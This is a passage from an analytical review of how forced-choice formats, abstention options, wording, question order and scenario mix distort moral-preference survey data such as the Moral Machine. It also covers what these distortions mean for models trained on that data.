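Changing the description barely affects support for ignoring gender, but it cuts support for ignoring age by almost half. In the 2025 study, 58.8% of answers on age favoured saving the young. The sample was small, but Bigman co-authored the study, and its result on age is closer to the Moral Machine's than to his earlier one. The objection about wording therefore holds for age but not for gender.

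The figures for the number of lives show how unclear "equally" is. If it means choosing at random, the car would kill the larger group about half the time, an outcome almost nobody picks when it is stated directly. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that many participants meant something else, perhaps that each life counts the same, which is a reason to save more lives.

### The sliders

Awad and colleagues also published data that the original Moral Machine paper had left out. After judging 13 dilemmas, users could agree to answer more questions, including a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Users could express equal concern by leaving a slider in the middle, with no words such as "kill" or "equally" to influence their choice. The analysis covers 585,531 users who moved at least one slider.

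Users' slider settings matched the strong preferences seen in the dilemmas for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common setting was the middle, which Awad and colleagues treat as confirmation that those preferences are weak. The two methods clearly differed only on social status. Users' choices in the dilemmas favoured people of higher status, but the most common slider setting was equality.

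The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas the user had just answered. A user whose forced choices had favoured the young would find the age slider already set towards the baby. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. Awad and colleagues stress that over 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one of the nine sliders, but only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the least-used one. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using only the sliders that people had moved. Untouched sliders therefore don't explain the pattern, but the starting positions could still have influenced where people moved the others.

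On age, this pull favoured the preference that the sliders were supposed to check, so the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence. On gender, many sliders probably started close to the middle anyway. On status, the starting estimates leaned towards high-status people, but the most common answer was still equality. That is the most persuasive finding in the slider data, and it counts against the forced choices.

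The Moral Machine's AMCE for status is 0.35, which corresponds to a 67.5–32.5 split and a utility gap of about 0.73. A model fitted to the dilemmas would learn that gap, even though users most often set the slider to equality when asked for their preference explicitly. Awad and colleagues think that the dilemmas may have exposed an implicit bias against low-status victims, and that users would probably be unhappy to see cars act on it. Even if people set the slider to equality because it looks better, their forced choices still reveal a preference they would not defend as a rule for cars.

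The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Under both methods, most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. With the reworded third answer, majorities under both methods also favor saving more people and sparing the law-abiding. The main disagreement is over age, where the result depends on how the survey describes the alternative.

### What a missing option can hide

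When people must choose whether a car should favour men or women, they are all recorded as favouring one or the other, including those who would rather skip the question. People would skip it for different reasons. Someone who is indifferent will accept any way of breaking the tie, even one that always favours women, while someone who believes in equal treatment will object to such a rule. Some may want the car to draw lots so that everyone has the same chance, and some may see strong reasons on both sides. Others refuse because they think the decision is not theirs to make. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites psychologists who found that people facing moral choices often "do not want to play god".

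The wish for a lottery may be less common than it appears. According to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, earlier research found that people were more outraged by a car that deliberately killed members of one social group than by a car that chose at random. They suggest that people like the lottery's impartiality rather than the lottery itself. Consistent with this, participants in their own study chose the neutral answer 76% of the time when it meant taking no action, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating.

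Equal treatment is especially hard to detect because it concerns a whole pattern of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. Suppose a person wants two goods shared between Ana and Ben, and a survey asks who should get the first. The fair choice is Ana if Ben gets the second good and Ben if Ana does, but the question doesn't mention the second good. The two considerations cancel, so even a tiny preference for Ana, who may be a relative, decides the answer. The same thing happens with the question about the second good. The model learns to give both goods to Ana, which is close to the worst possible rule for someone who cares almost entirely about sharing.

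Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out perfectly in this way, no number of comparisons about single cases can reveal how much it matters to the respondent. The proof assumes that respondents give no special weight to any one way of handling the other cases. A respondent who assumed the rest of the goods would be shared fairly might answer differently.

Their definition of equal treatment also applies to cars. If two crashes are identical except that a woman stands in the car's path in one and a man in the other, equal treatment requires the car to stay on course in both or swerve in both. It can save the woman in one crash as long as it would save the man in the other. The principle therefore doesn't determine whom to save in a single crash, so when people are asked about only one, slight preferences decide their answers. Bigman and Gray's gender result fits this pattern,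 with near-universal support for equality when it was an option and a lopsided vote for women when it wasn't.

### Indifference and conflict

Flanigan and Si also separate indifference from conflict by adding up the reasons for each option instead of looking only at the difference between them. Let *s*<sup>+</sup> be the total strength of a person's reasons for option A, and *s*<sup>−</sup> the total for option B. Then

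$$r = s^{+} + s^{-}, \qquad \kappa = s^{+} - s^{-}$$

where *r* measures how much is at stake for the person and *κ* how clearly the reasons favour one side. Indifference means that *r* is small, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Conflict means that *r* is large but *κ* is small in comparison, as in a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only *κ*. Reasons of 0.45 against 0.40 and reasons of 0.05 against 0 both give a difference of 0.05, so the model predicts the same answers to an agonising question and a trivial one.

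People often feel conflicted about these choices. Flanigan and Si examined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that a choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 participants. One of them, choosing between a patient with a dependent and a patient who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

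To estimate how much forced choices distort the results, they simulated people with five priorities of varying importance and used a standard learning algorithm to question each one, always requiring a choice between two options. When undecided, the simulated people chose at random, followed their most important relevant priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The error in the learned priorities was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When simulated people fell back on their top priority, the algorithm overestimated its importance in 38 of 40 runs.

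The resulting decisions were still usually good. On average they lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, because somewhat inaccurate weights seldom change which of five candidates ranks best. The worst single decisions lost between 17% and 39%. Forced answers may therefore be adequate for a system that makes many routine choices, but much less so for anyone who reads the weights as a statement of what people value or worries about rare cases.

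### Indecision about kidneys

McElfresh and colleagues asked participants 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Sixty participants had to choose a patient. Another 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and they gave that answer 275 times out of 930, or 30%.

Analysts usually either drop coin-flip answers or split them equally between the options. If either method were right, its result should match the forced group's, apart from chance. In the forced group, the more popular patient got 83.4% of the votes. Dropping the coin flips from the other group gives 88.7%, and splitting them gives 77.3%. Statistical tests rejected both methods. If the two groups had the same views, the undecided participants would have given about 71% of their votes to the more popular patient when forced, which means they leaned the same way as everyone else but less strongly.

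The same calculation on Bigman and Gray's data shows how much depends on the treatment of neutral answers. These are the utility gaps that a Bradley-Terry model would learn:

| Gap in favour of | Forced choice | Neutral answers dropped | Neutral answers split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more popular kidney patient | 1.62 | 2.06 | 1.22 |
| Children over elderly people | 3.20 | 3.79 | 0.44 |
| More people over fewer | 5.52 | 5.30 | 1.38 |

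The middle column depends on very few dissenters, about six people for age and four for number. Still, dropping neutral answers clearly doesn't remove the hidden tie. For age, it increases the gap, because only people with a definite preference remain, and nearly all of them prefer children.

Why do people flip the coin? McElfresh and colleagues collected explanations from philosophy, psychology and consumer research and turned them into competing models. The standard explanation is that the options seem about equally good. In that model, if *d* is the difference in utility between the patients and *λ* is the person's readiness to flip a coin,

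$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}}$$

When *λ* is 1, the chance of a coin flip is 58% if the patients are equal and 27% if they differ by 2. In other models, people flip a coin when both patients have a strong claim, when both have a weak one, or when neither is better in every respect. These models correspond to findings about shoppers, who put off choosing between two very attractive products because giving one up feels unpleasant, and who buy nothing if no product appeals to them enough.

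The researchers fitted the models to a second survey, in which each participant compared 40 pairs of patients. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the "about equally good" model fitted best for 29 and the "both have a strong claim" model fitted best for 22. The ordinary choice model, which has no special account of indecision, fitted best for only five. A flexible neural network fitted best for another 30, but it doesn't explain why they flipped. A coin flip doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, and the models learned from 20 answers per person, which is too few to identify any individual's reasons with much confidence.

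Forced choice seems to give roughly the right priorities for attributes that people want to take into account. The fitted weights were similar whether or not people could flip a coin, and both groups preferred younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents.

A dataset of forced choices has no examples of people declining to choose, so a model trained on it cannot learn when they would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that language models rarely chose to flip a coin between patients in kidney allocation dilemmas, even when the prompt offered that option. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models choose it more often, though their pattern of choices still did not fully match people's. The study does not attribute the low rate of coin flips to forced-choice training data, which is only one possible cause.

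### When people can abstain

Forcing respondents to choose can reverse the sign of an average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* (2024) shows that this depends on how many respondents would rather abstain than accept an option without the feature they want, and on how those respondents rank the remaining options.

Suppose a survey asks people to choose between "youngest first" and "longest wait" as ways to allocate kidneys, and 60% of them think only a lottery is fair. This group abstains if it can and otherwise picks "youngest first" as the lesser evil. The other 40% prefer "longest wait". If everyone must choose, "youngest first" wins by 60% to 40%. If people can abstain, nobody chooses "youngest first" and 40% choose "longest wait". Although people's views are the same in both cases, the effect of "youngest first" goes from plus 20 percentage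 points to minus 40.

The study also replicated two published conjoint experiments and found that leaving out a realistic option to abstain could change the estimates. In one replication, which Miller and Ziegler (2022) preregistered, some respondents had to choose between two news stories, while others, assigned at random, could choose neither. The version with abstention is closer to real life because people can ignore the news.

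When surveys ask whether people would pay for a public good, those who would rather abstain rarely answer at random if forced to choose. *Opt-Out Responses and Consequentiality*, by Hwang and Petrolia, describes an experiment in which adding a way to opt out left the share of "yes" answers almost unchanged. This implies that those who opted out would otherwise have said "no". Without that option, their reluctance to commit would look like opposition to the project.

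Whether an abstention option makes a moral dataset more accurate depends on the decision the data will inform. A doctor with one donor kidney and two patients who need it has to give it to one of them, and a car with failed brakes will hit one group or the other. If the designers of a system had only two rules to choose from, a survey would need to measure which of the two people prefer, even if they would rather have a third. But a designer can also program a car to stay on course whoever is in front of it, and a hospital can hold a lottery. The Moral Machine did not offer such rules as answers, although the people it was meant to inform could have chosen them.

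## How much do wording and order change moral answers?

The wording of a question can steer respondents even when it offers every answer they might want to give. The standard example from survey research is the difference between "forbid" and "allow". Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) mention in *Annotation Sensitivity* that asking whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television gets different answers from asking whether it should allow them. The two questions are logically the same, since not allowing the advertisements means forbidding them, but more people will refuse to allow something than will agree to forbid it. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people with weak opinions avoid agreeing to it but are more willing to say no to "allow".

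Suppose that 40% of people firmly want the advertisements banned, 40% firmly want to keep them, and 20% hardly care and say no to whichever question they get. The "forbid" version would record 40% against the advertisements, and the "allow" version would record 60%. Models trained on the two versions would learn opposite majorities from the same population. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones, as Kern and colleagues note, and moral questions ask for opinions.

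### Saving and killing

Moral dilemmas are usually worded to describe either who lives or who dies. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas in "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas in "save" wording. In one, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. More people agreed with diverting it when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one, although both groups knew that diverting the trolley would save five and kill one. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* randomly assigned 591 undergraduates to positive, neutral or negative descriptions of such cases and also found that the description affected their judgments.

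In the most studied example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everyone would. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose that programme, but only 22% did when the same result was described as "400 people will die".

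McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in all. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the two wordings in standard deviations. Among experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average was 0.50. A standard conversion puts this on the scale of the Bradley-Terry model:

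$$\text{shift in log-odds} \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}}\, d \approx 1.81\, d$$

A *d* of 0.50 is therefore a shift of about 0.91. On a question where opinion is evenly divided, 61% would choose an option under one wording and 39% under the other. For comparison, the Moral Machine's utility gap is 1.07 for age and 0.24 for gender.

The true average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish large effects. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a suspicious cluster of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. They added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing studies and estimated an average *d* of 0.22, which is a shift of 0.40, or 55% against 45%. This correction assumes that the shortage of small studies with weak effects is due to studies going unpublished, but real differences between small and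 large studies could explain some of it.

Even so, neither figure describes moral questions in general. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or an adaptation of it. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, but effects did not clearly differ between students and non-students, between online and laboratory studies, or between scenarios with and without a risk to human life.

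Training in philosophy doesn't make people less sensitive to wording either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Some problems asked them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble over how many people would survive. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. This shift of about 2.1 in log-odds is more than twice the published average. Among the other participants, the share fell from 83% to 43%. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took almost twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much.

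Some researchers question whether these answers are mistakes. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die, in which case the certain programme is better under the first description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each participant saw two problems, one in each wording, and the answers to the second were closer to an even split. If the two wordings simply meant different things to participants, the effect should have been the same both times.

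### How many people change their answer?

In a review titled *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that most moral judgments stay the same when wording or order changes. In one experiment it covers, participants read about a man who lies about a defect in a car he is selling, once to a stranger and once to a friend. Lying to the friend was judged worse by 88% of participants who read the stranger case first and 66% of those who read the friend case first. Demaree-Cotton interprets this to mean that order determined the answers of 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order. Across the statistically significant effects in the review, an average of 80% of answers were stable.

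The average leaves out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas, because participants in those studies decided what to do rather than what is morally right. It also leaves out comparisons that found no effect, which would have raised it. Demaree-Cotton is arguing against the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who claimed that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support and gave a 45% chance of error as clearly too high. By that standard, a 20% chance of error may be tolerable.

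McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups is not the chance that a given person's judgment depends on the frame. The difference shows only the net movement. If some people change from yes to no and others from no to yes, they cancel out. With *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> as the shares who say yes in each version, the most that follows is

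$$|p_1-p_2| \;\le\; \text{share who would change} \;\le\; \min(p_1+p_2,\; 2-p_1-p_2)$$

For the car seller, this gives a range of 22% to 46%. Researchers can narrow the range by giving the same people both versions, but participants may notice the repetition and try to be consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment even when their verdict stays the same.

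For a moral preference dataset, the net movement matters more, because a model that pools everyone's answers learns only the share who gave each one. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is less reassuring here, since a change in wording can move support from 60% to 40% and reverse the majority even if 80% of people would give the same answer to both versions. The same change could do little harm on a question with 95% support.

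### A human, a machine or its designers

Changing who acts can matter as much as changing the verb. In one of the trolley experiments that Demaree-Cotton reviews, 65% of participants thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when the person acting was "you", and 90% when it was "John". In another experiment, about shooting one captive to save the rest, 19% of non-philosophers thought "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% thought "Jim" was. Philosophers showed the reverse pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are framing effects in the strict sense. People know a great deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, so they may have good reasons to judge the two cases differently.

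The same question arises when the actor is a machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) described a runaway mine train to 1,002 American adults. The train will crash and kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert the train.

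| Who the participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot got statistically indistinguishable judgments, but mentioning engineers lowered approval of the robot by about ten percentage points on both questions. This is close to a pure framing effect, because any such robot has been programmed by somebody and participants learned almost nothing new from the added words. The engineers also got less approval than the repairman, by about eight points on each question, though with roughly 250 people per version these gaps are on the edge of statistical significance.

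The lower approval for the engineers may be more than an artifact. An engineer who writes a rule decides every future case in advance and has time to think about it, whereas the repairman faces one emergency. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have disliked turning a tragic exception into a policy or objected to giving a machine such a decision. In the written explanations, which the researchers sorted with the help of a language model, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot objected that robots are not moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the plain robot.

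Someone who wants to train a model therefore has to decide which question to ask. The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, while Bigman and Gray asked people how to program cars. The second wording may have made participants more reluctant to trade one life against another, and so more willing to choose equal treatment. The mine train experiment didn't offer equal treatment as an option, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement between the two projects comes from this effect of wording.

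Answers also depend on whether a survey asks if an act is permissible or if it should be done. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 said it was permissible but should not happen. For these 13% of participants, the choice of question would determine whether their answer was labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

### Pictures and descriptions in the Moral Machine

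The Moral Machine kept its written descriptions behind a button to reduce reading effort. Each description listed the characters on one side of the dilemma, what would happen to them, and the meaning of any crossing signals. Awad and colleagues found that the attributes had larger effects in dilemmas where users had opened the description than in those where they had not. They infer that some users failed to recognise the characters from the pictures alone, and that the published effects may therefore be too small.

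That is plausible, because mistaking an elderly man for an ordinary adult would weaken the measured preference for the young. But users chose whether to press the button, and those who did were probably paying more attention. Careful users would show larger effects with or without the text. The words may also have influenced answers directly, since a list that includes "elderly man" and "girl" draws attention to age, which a small drawing may not. Separating these explanations would require a split-ballot experiment that shows the description to a random half of users.

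The comparison between devices has the same limitation. Desktop users saw both outcomes side by side, while phone users saw one at a time, with smaller characters. Awad and colleagues found some differences between the two groups, but none was very large or changed the direction of an effect. Because people choose their own devices, differences between the users could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the screens.

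### When one dilemma affects the next

Earlier questions can influence later answers, an effect called carryover. Trolley cases show it clearly because philosophers have designed pairs of them with the same outcome but different methods. In the footbridge case, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, a side track with one person on it curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits that person and stops.

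In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people's judgments of the Loop case depend on which case they read before it. According to Demaree-Cotton's figures, 34% of people who first read the ordinary switch case denied that diverting the trolley was permissible, compared with 56% of those who first read the footbridge case. Thomson had used the Loop case to challenge the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Liao and colleagues argue that an intuition this dependent on context is poor evidence for or against the doctrine.

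Schwitzgebel and Cushman also measured carryover in their 2015 study. Each participant rated the switch case and one other case, in random order. The other was either a version of the footbridge case or one in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") through 4 (neutral) to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

| Action | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
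|---|---|---|
| Pushing the victim | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the victim | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Diverting the trolley with a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who had seen no other case rated diverting the trolley as mildly good, while those who had just judged one of the harsher cases rated it as mildly bad. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between diverting the trolley and pushing someone. The share who gave both the same rating was 24% when diverting came first and 45% when pushing came first.

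The philosophers were no more consistent than the other academics, which was also the main result of a 2012 study by the same researchers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings to the two cases they saw when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialists are more consistent. In 2012, the order also seemed to affect the general principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards, when 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. That result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%.

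Order affects some moral judgments more than others. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) had participants judge five trolley cases in sequence. When the most acceptable case came first, 32% said that the switch should not be used, compared with 68% when the least acceptable case came first. The share who rejected pushing the man barely changed, at 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, but an earlier experiment in Demaree-Cotton's review found the same pattern. Acceptance of diverting the trolley fell from 94% to 78% when the footbridge case came first, while acceptance of pushing stayed just under half in either order. People who have just condemned one killing may find it awkward to approve of the next, but approving of the switch doesn't seem to make them feel committed to approving of the push.

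Petrinovich and O'Neill also tested the effect of order in three series of dilemmas. Order changed the answers in the series built around a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in the other two.

Judging a scenario can also affect answers to a different type of question. After the mine train scenario, Chen and Xie asked participants how important purity (avoiding contamination and disgust) is when judging humans and when judging AI systems. In every version, participants rated purity as more important for AI, but the gap was 1.85 points among those who had judged the repairman and 1.33 among those who had judged the robot. This was an exploratory result that the researchers had not planned to test.

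### Why the Moral Machine's averages barely changed

The trolley experiments give reason to expect order effects in a survey of 13 dilemmas in a row. Awad and colleagues checked for them by calculating each AMCE separately for dilemmas at each position, from first to thirteenth. The estimates varied only slightly between positions, and no effect changed direction. The website also played a short animation between dilemmas to help users clear their minds.

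This check would have detected an order effect like the one in the trolley study, where the difference between pushing the victim and using the switch was 2.3 points in the ratings people gave first and only 1.0 in the ratings they gave second. A similar effect in the Moral Machine would have made answers to the first dilemma differ from answers to the other twelve. No such difference appeared, which is good evidence that carryover did not shift the published averages by much. The dilemmas may also be too alike to produce a strong contrast, since they all involve a car with failed brakes and none involves anything as repellent as pushing a man off a bridge.

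But averages can be stable across positions even if each answer depends on the dilemma before it. Suppose that 75% of people would spare the young in an age dilemma shown on its own. After some dilemmas the figure rises to 85%, perhaps because a child has just died in the previous picture, and after others it falls to 65%. If both kinds are equally common and the order is random, the average is 75% at all thirteen positions. The published check would miss this difference of 20 percentage points because it sorts answers only by position. To detect it, the analysts would have to sort answers by what the previous dilemma contained.

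Order effects that cancel across millions of people barely distort a national or global average. They matter more for models of individuals, such as those Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to about 14 comparisons per person, because each user saw only one order and 14 answers are too few for its effects to cancel. A user who happened to get several dilemmas in an order that favoured children would seem to care more about age than an otherwise identical user who did not. Averaging the individual models removes most of this error, but a system that relied on one person's model would keep it.

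### The left and right sides of the screen

An order effect can also come from where an option appears. Awad and colleagues tested this by calculating the AMCEs separately for outcomes shown on the left and on the right. The two sets of estimates were very similar, which suggests that the side made no difference.

With two options and a forced choice, however, the comparison could hardly have come out any other way. Take the earlier example, in which respondents choose A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. They then choose B 62% of the time on the left and 18% on the right. The effect of being A instead of B is 82 − 62 = 20 points on the left and 38 − 18 = 20 points on the right. In general, if *a* is the share who choose A when it is on the left and *c* is the share who choose B when it is on the left,

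$$\text{left: } a - c, \qquad \text{right: } (1-c) - (1-a) = a - c$$

The two are equal however strong the side preference is, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. The small differences Awad and colleagues found probably come from their weights, which can differ between the two sides of a dilemma. A simple count of how often users picked the left-hand picture would have been more informative. Because the sides were assigned at random, a strong side preference would only have made the published effects somewhat too small.

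### The results page

After 13 dilemmas, the Moral Machine showed users a summary of their choices and how they compared with other people's. Users could then start another session, where their answers might partly be reactions to that summary. Someone who learned that they had spared fewer women than most people might spare more in the next round, while someone who enjoyed being unusual might spare even fewer.

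Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each user's first completed session, which also stopped enthusiastic users from counting more than once. The effects agreed with those from the full data in direction and size, but this restriction excludes everyone who left before the thirteenth dilemma.

The first sessions make up much of the full data, which makes comparing the two less sensitive. The average user made about 17 decisions, so first sessions could supply up to three-quarters of the total. If a quarter of all answers came from people who had seen the results page, and their preference for the young was weaker by 0.10, the effect in the full data would be only 0.025 lower than in the first sessions. Comparing the first and second sessions of the same users would be a sharper test of how they react to the page. The existing check is enough for the published averages,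 because it shows that any reaction was too small or too rare to change them much.

The survey about users' backgrounds always came after a set of dilemmas, so the dilemmas could also have influenced the survey answers. Awad and colleagues consider this risk low, but higher for political and religious views than for facts such as age or income. After deciding who should die in 13 dilemmas, a user may describe their faith a little differently than they would have beforehand, which makes comparisons between religious and non-religious users harder to interpret.

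### Order in labelling tasks

The people who label data for AI models answer far more questions in a row than visitors to the Moral Machine, and often several about the same item. In 2022, Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, and varied how the two questions were presented. Kern and colleagues report that annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive changed less, from 35.4% to 33.8%. With both questions on one screen, the figures were 41.3% for hate speech and 40.0% for offensive language.

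One possible reason is that annotators who see an ugly tweet want to object to it somehow. If they have only been asked about hate speech so far, they use that label. If they have already called the tweet offensive, they may feel free to apply the stricter definition of hate speech. The percentages alone cannot confirm this.

Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment, randomly assigning 917 annotators to five versions of a task that used 3,000 tweets. When the two questions alternated from tweet to tweet, order mattered much less than before. Annotators labelled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. In two other versions, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then the other question for the same tweets. They labelled 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they answered that question first and 54.4% when they answered it second,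 perhaps because they were tired by the second round. Layout mattered at least as much as order. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8%, when everything was on one screen, to 33.5%, when annotators judged all the tweets for hate speech first.

A shift of seven percentage points is modest compared with those in the disease problem, but a labelling project may not randomize question order to cancel it out. If every annotator answers the hate speech question first, the training data contains the full shift, and the dataset has no answers collected in another order for comparison.

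## How does the mix of scenarios affect the values a model learns?

An AMCE is an average over the dilemmas the designers chose to show, so the same people can produce a different AMCE when they see a different mix. For example, the Moral Machine's effect of age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.245 if dilemmas between groups of the same age had as much weight as dilemmas between groups of different ages.

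An ordinary conjoint experiment would yield the smaller figure, 24.5 points. Researchers usually draw the two options in such experiments independently, and the AMCE measures the effect of changing one group from old to young while the other stays the same. If the other group is old, this change raises the first group's chance of survival from 50% to 74.5%. In the Moral Machine, both groups change at once, which doubles the effect.

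The mix also affects the ranking of the nine attributes. The extra dilemmas would halve five effects but not the one for number, and Awad and colleagues expected them to raise the effects of inaction, lawfulness and being a pedestrian. Number would then rank first. Lawfulness, whose effect was already above 0.35, would overtake age, and age would drop out of the top three that they proposed as building blocks for machine ethics. The site later added a few such dilemmas, but they left these out of the main results because they thought including them would make the comparison between the nine attributes unfair. Their objection is reasonable, but the published mix is no more neutral than one that includes the extra dilemmas.

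The three effects would rise because a weak preference matters most when the options are otherwise nearly equal. Suppose inaction is worth 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If two groups are equally valued, a group is 10 percentage points more likely to survive when inaction saves it than when saving it requires action. If one group is already ahead by 3, the same preference adds less than 2 points.

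The Moral Machine's own data contain a similar contrast. In the dilemmas about species, the effect of being human was larger than 0.49. In the completely random dilemmas, respondents spared a lone cat only 16 percentage points less often than a lone adult. The doubling explains part of the gap. The rest probably arises because a lone character in a random dilemma often faces a larger group, and respondents tend to spare the group whoever the lone character is.

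### When a Bradley-Terry weight stays put

A correctly specified Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this problem, because its predictions depend only on the difference between the two sides. When both sides are young and otherwise alike, the difference is zero and the model predicts 50%, whatever weight it gives to youth. These dilemmas carry no information about that weight, so adding them leaves it at 1.07.

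The weight does move if the preference for the young depends on something the model leaves out. In the lower half of this table, respondents favour the young by 1.5 when there are no crossing signals and by 0.5 when there are, but the model has only one weight for age:

| Preference for the young | Dilemmas shown | AMCE | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.07 | Young against old only | 0.49 | 1.07 |
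| Always 1.07 | Half of them same age against same age | 0.245 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 or 0.5 | 80% without signals | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 or 0.5 | 50% without signals | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 or 0.5 | 20% without signals | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Leaving out an attribute that matters can shift the weight even without such an interaction. Suppose crossing legally has a weight of 1 and the model leaves it out. In dilemmas where one group, chosen at random, crosses legally and the other illegally, the learned weight for age falls from 1.07 to 0.86. It falls because the logistic curve flattens, which also shrank the gap when options appeared on random sides of the screen.

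Anyone who scores a language model by its AMCEs therefore has to test it on the same mix of scenarios that people saw. Otherwise, a model with exactly human preferences could look misaligned.

### The share of dilemmas with crossing signals

Awad and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting to make up for the smaller share of dilemmas with crossing signals. This method weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability that the site would show that legal situation, so that each situation has the same total weight. If 60% of groups had no signal, 20% crossed legally and 20% crossed illegally, an answer about a group with no signal would have a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and an answer about either of the other groups would have a weight of 1/0.2, or 5.

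Suppose the effect of gender is 0.20 without signals and 0.05 with them, because respondents decide many of the signal cases by the law. The unweighted average would be 0.14, and the weighted average, with equal thirds, would be 0.10. On roads where almost nobody crosses at a signal, the average would be close to 0.20. Awad and colleagues call the site's proportions indefensible because they don't match reality, but equal thirds don't match it either. A model trained on the raw answers learns from the site's proportions unless its developers apply weights.

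Political scientists have measured how much such choices matter. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies published in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 made every value of every attribute equally likely. They reanalysed one in which Ono and Burden had asked 1,583 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary politicians who differed in 13 attributes. Two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the 296 real Republicans then in Congress (one pro-choice and two neutral).

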